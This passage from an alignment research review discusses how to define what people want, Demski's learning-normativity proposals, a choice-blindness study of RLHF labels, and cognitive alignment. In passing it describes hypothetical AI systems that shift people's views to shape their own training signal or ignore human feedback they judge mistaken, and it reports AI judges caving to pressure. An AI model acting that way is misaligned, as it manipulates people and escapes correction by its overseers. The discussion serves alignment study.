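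He also wanted to separate two problems. One is to describe an idealised process that defines what people want, such as HCH or a single person who deliberates for as long as she likes. The other is to find a practical way to approximate that process's result. Researchers can study how well amplification and debate approximate it while assuming the definition is good enough.

This separation also suggests defining manipulation as pushing a person away from what she would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, discusses this idea in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a later review of attempts to define manipulation and related concepts. He thinks it is worth considering but doesn't know what training would give an AI system such an abstract aim, and he regards the general problem as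 unsolved.

Krueger's distinction makes it clearer that "what she wants is what she would conclude after unlimited deliberation" is itself a rule for inferring a person's wishes from her reasoning. HCH and a single person thinking for a million years are different versions of this rule, and they may not reach the same conclusions. Shah's argument requires developers to accept a rule of this kind, though they don't have to write it as a formula.

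Krueger himself noted that researchers can test the approximation against a person's decisions only on questions that the person can settle in a reasonable time. For questions that would take her billions of years, they have to hope that the system generalises well. Another participant pointed out that if researchers treat human deliberation as a black box, they can never rule out that their tests missed some type of question. To rule that out, they would have to assume something about how people reason.

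The standard may also change while the system is learning it. Byrnes considers letting an AI learn from people which conversations are good and which are manipulative, an idea close to Shah's proposal. He worries that the AI could slowly change people's opinions about this, and would then be learning from opinions it had shaped. He is writing about a hypothetical AI whose motivations resemble those of a human brain, and he explicitly doesn't comment on language models. But the concern also applies to debate if developers keep updating the judge with verdicts from people who have spent years reading AI arguments.

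### Feedback about feedback

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, proposes in *Learning Normativity* that an AI system should be able to reinterpret everything people tell it, including what they say about how to interpret them. He compares this to learning a language. Speakers make mistakes, and even linguists can't state all the rules of grammar. Yet nearly everyone learns what counts as correct, and some people learn to write better than their teachers. Demski calls this "learning normativity", where normativity is roughly what people mean by "should".

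For example, a planner might reject a tram route and later tell the system to give less weight to ratings she makes just before lunch. If the system then ignores too many of them, she can complain about that. Her rejection is feedback about a route, her warning is about her ratings, and her complaint is about how the system responded to the warning. If researchers hard-code how the system interprets feedback at any of these levels, their mistakes at that level become permanent. Demski therefore wants the system to learn at all levels. People can give explicit feedback at only so many of them, as he grants in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, so lessons from one level have to carry over to the others.

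This would also address a weakness of HCH. In the discussion of *Learning Normativity*, one participant argued that people who noticed a systematic flaw in HCH's reasoning would have no systematic way to correct it. Another thought that HCH could correct itself if each person had enough time and the tree was deep enough, since a person in the tree can ask how to answer a type of question before answering one. Demski agrees that amplification has this ability in spirit, but it depends on the person thinking to ask.

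Demski has not found a design that meets his requirements. His first attempt used quantilizers, which pick at random from the better-scoring options in a mostly safe set instead of always picking the top one. He thought the design's biggest problem was its lack of reinterpretable feedback.

His second design, in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, resembles amplification. Question-answering systems help to choose their successors over many rounds. The first round takes human feedback literally, and later rounds can reinterpret it. Demski wants the system to be free to conclude that people meant something other than what they said, but a system with that freedom could find a reason to ignore them altogether. Starting from the literal feedback is meant to prevent this, and in the idealised version that feedback always shapes the starting point. In practice, people would add feedback during training,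 and Demski warns that a partly trained system might ignore new feedback on matters where it is sure they are mistaken.

The risk can also build up. If one option in 100,000 is catastrophic and a quantilizer picks from the best 1%, the chance of a catastrophe is at most 1 in 1,000. Over a hundred rounds, that limit rises to 1 in 10. Demski hoped that later rounds would get better at spotting catastrophes, but he had no argument that they would improve fast enough.

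Shah doubted that people could give good feedback at arbitrarily high levels, because people thinking about general methods often overlook considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. He also thought that Demski was asking for more than necessary, since an interpretation of feedback that is wrong in places can still lead to good outcomes, especially if the system's notion of helpfulness is roughly right. He suspected that the Boltzmann rule works well in practice simply because it treats feedback as uncertain.

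This is a reasonable reply to Demski, but it weakens Shah's own case for amplification and debate. If an interpretation only has to be good enough, a written rule might be good enough too. The choice then depends on which method goes wrong less often and how easily a system in training can exploit each one's mistakes.

### Reasons for choices that people didn't make

Demski's approach relies on people being able to notice and explain how they judge. Psychologists have doubted this ability for decades, and Wu tested it in RLHF.

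Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and chose the better one in each pair. For some pairs, they then saw one response alone, labeled as their choice, and had to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the response shown was the one they had rejected. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for failing to notice such a swap.

| What the explanation contained | Number of 200 swaps | Share |
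|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the response they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the response they had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Only vague praise | 71 | 35.5% |

Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

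The swap happened after people had chosen, so an ordinary RLHF system would already have recorded their actual choices. Wu presents this as a problem for preference labels, but it doesn't show that those choices were arbitrary. The experiment more directly tests stated reasons. In about a fifth of the swaps, people gave specific reasons for preferring a response they had just rejected.

The results don't entirely discredit stated reasons, however. Among the explanations that missed the swap but were specific enough to trace, 62% fit the person's real choice. AI models sorted the explanations, and their sorting was then checked manually. People may have remembered why they chose a response without noticing that a different one was on the screen. The test was also unusually hard because participants couldn't see the two responses side by side when they explained their choice, whereas annotators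 on professional platforms often can.

The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the mismatch may be reasonable disagreement about what makes a response better. Wu also trained reward models after deliberately reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% lowered a small model's accuracy by just 0.9 percentage points, so developers might not notice errors on that scale. But missing a swap doesn't reverse a label, so the experiment with people can't show how many labels are wrong in practice.

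In amplification, a person can ask a subquestion without knowing why it occurred to her, because the subquestion is part of the work rather than a report about her own mind. A verdict in a debate isn't a report about her own mind either. But researchers who ask judges to explain their verdicts, in order to check that they found the real flaw, would be relying on the kind of explanation that Wu's participants got wrong. Asking for reasons before the verdict, while both arguments are still on the screen, would probably help. Wu similarly recommends having people state their criteria before they commit to a choice.

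Using AI judges would not avoid the problem. When Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had chosen the other response, nine of them almost always corrected the mistake. But when Wu stated their choice correctly and urged them to reconsider, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time. In a debate both sides push, which may cancel some of this effect, but debaters still have a reason to insist instead of argue if the judge gives in this easily.

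### Training models to reason like their users

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, propose making human reasoning the explicit target. They want AI systems to reason as their users would with enough time and information, and to describe this reasoning truthfully, which they call cognitive alignment. Amplification doesn't require cognitive alignment, since it trains the model only on answers.

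Keswani and colleagues make an argument about trust, not about what feedback means. They surveyed 150 people in the United States about three imaginary AI systems that were equally accurate. One reasoned like a thoughtful person, one reasoned in an unfamiliar way but explained itself accurately, and one couldn't explain itself. About 87% of participants could imagine situations in which they would prefer the one that reasoned like a person. A clear majority preferred it in 5 of 16 areas, including moral dilemmas, bail decisions and military targeting. For predicting the weather, many had no preference. The survey shows that some people want systems that reason like a person, at least when they are as accurate as the alternatives, but not that anyone can build them. Keswani and colleagues offer a research agenda instead of a trained model.

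The first obstacle is finding out how people reason. Suppose a doctor follows the rule that nobody over 70 gets a kidney ahead of a younger patient. A model that subtracts a few points for each year of age could predict most of her decisions, but it would get her decision wrong for a 71-year-old in urgent need. Keswani and colleagues point out that researchers often fit additive models like this, while many people who described their decisions in interviews used thresholds. They suggest combining several sources of evidence, such as tracking which facts people look at first, changing a feature they say is important to see whether their choice changes, and asking them directly. They concede that people can't always explain their reasoning accurately, but cite evidence that self-reports are more informative than many alternatives.

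These sources can conflict. In one example from Keswani and colleagues, a hiring manager says she values educational diversity, but her choices strongly favour graduates of elite universities. A system will copy that preference if it learns from her choices, but not if it learns from her explanation. The researchers would show her the conflict and ask whether the system should change its model of her or she should change her decision.

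This seems sensible, and it is close to what Demski means by feedback on the interpretation of feedback. It also means that the system still has to interpret her, even if it learns her reasoning directly. If she says her preference for elite degrees was a bias, the system has to trust her explanation over dozens of her choices. If she says the preference reflects what the job needs, the system has to decide whether she has discovered a real reason or made one up to fit what she did.
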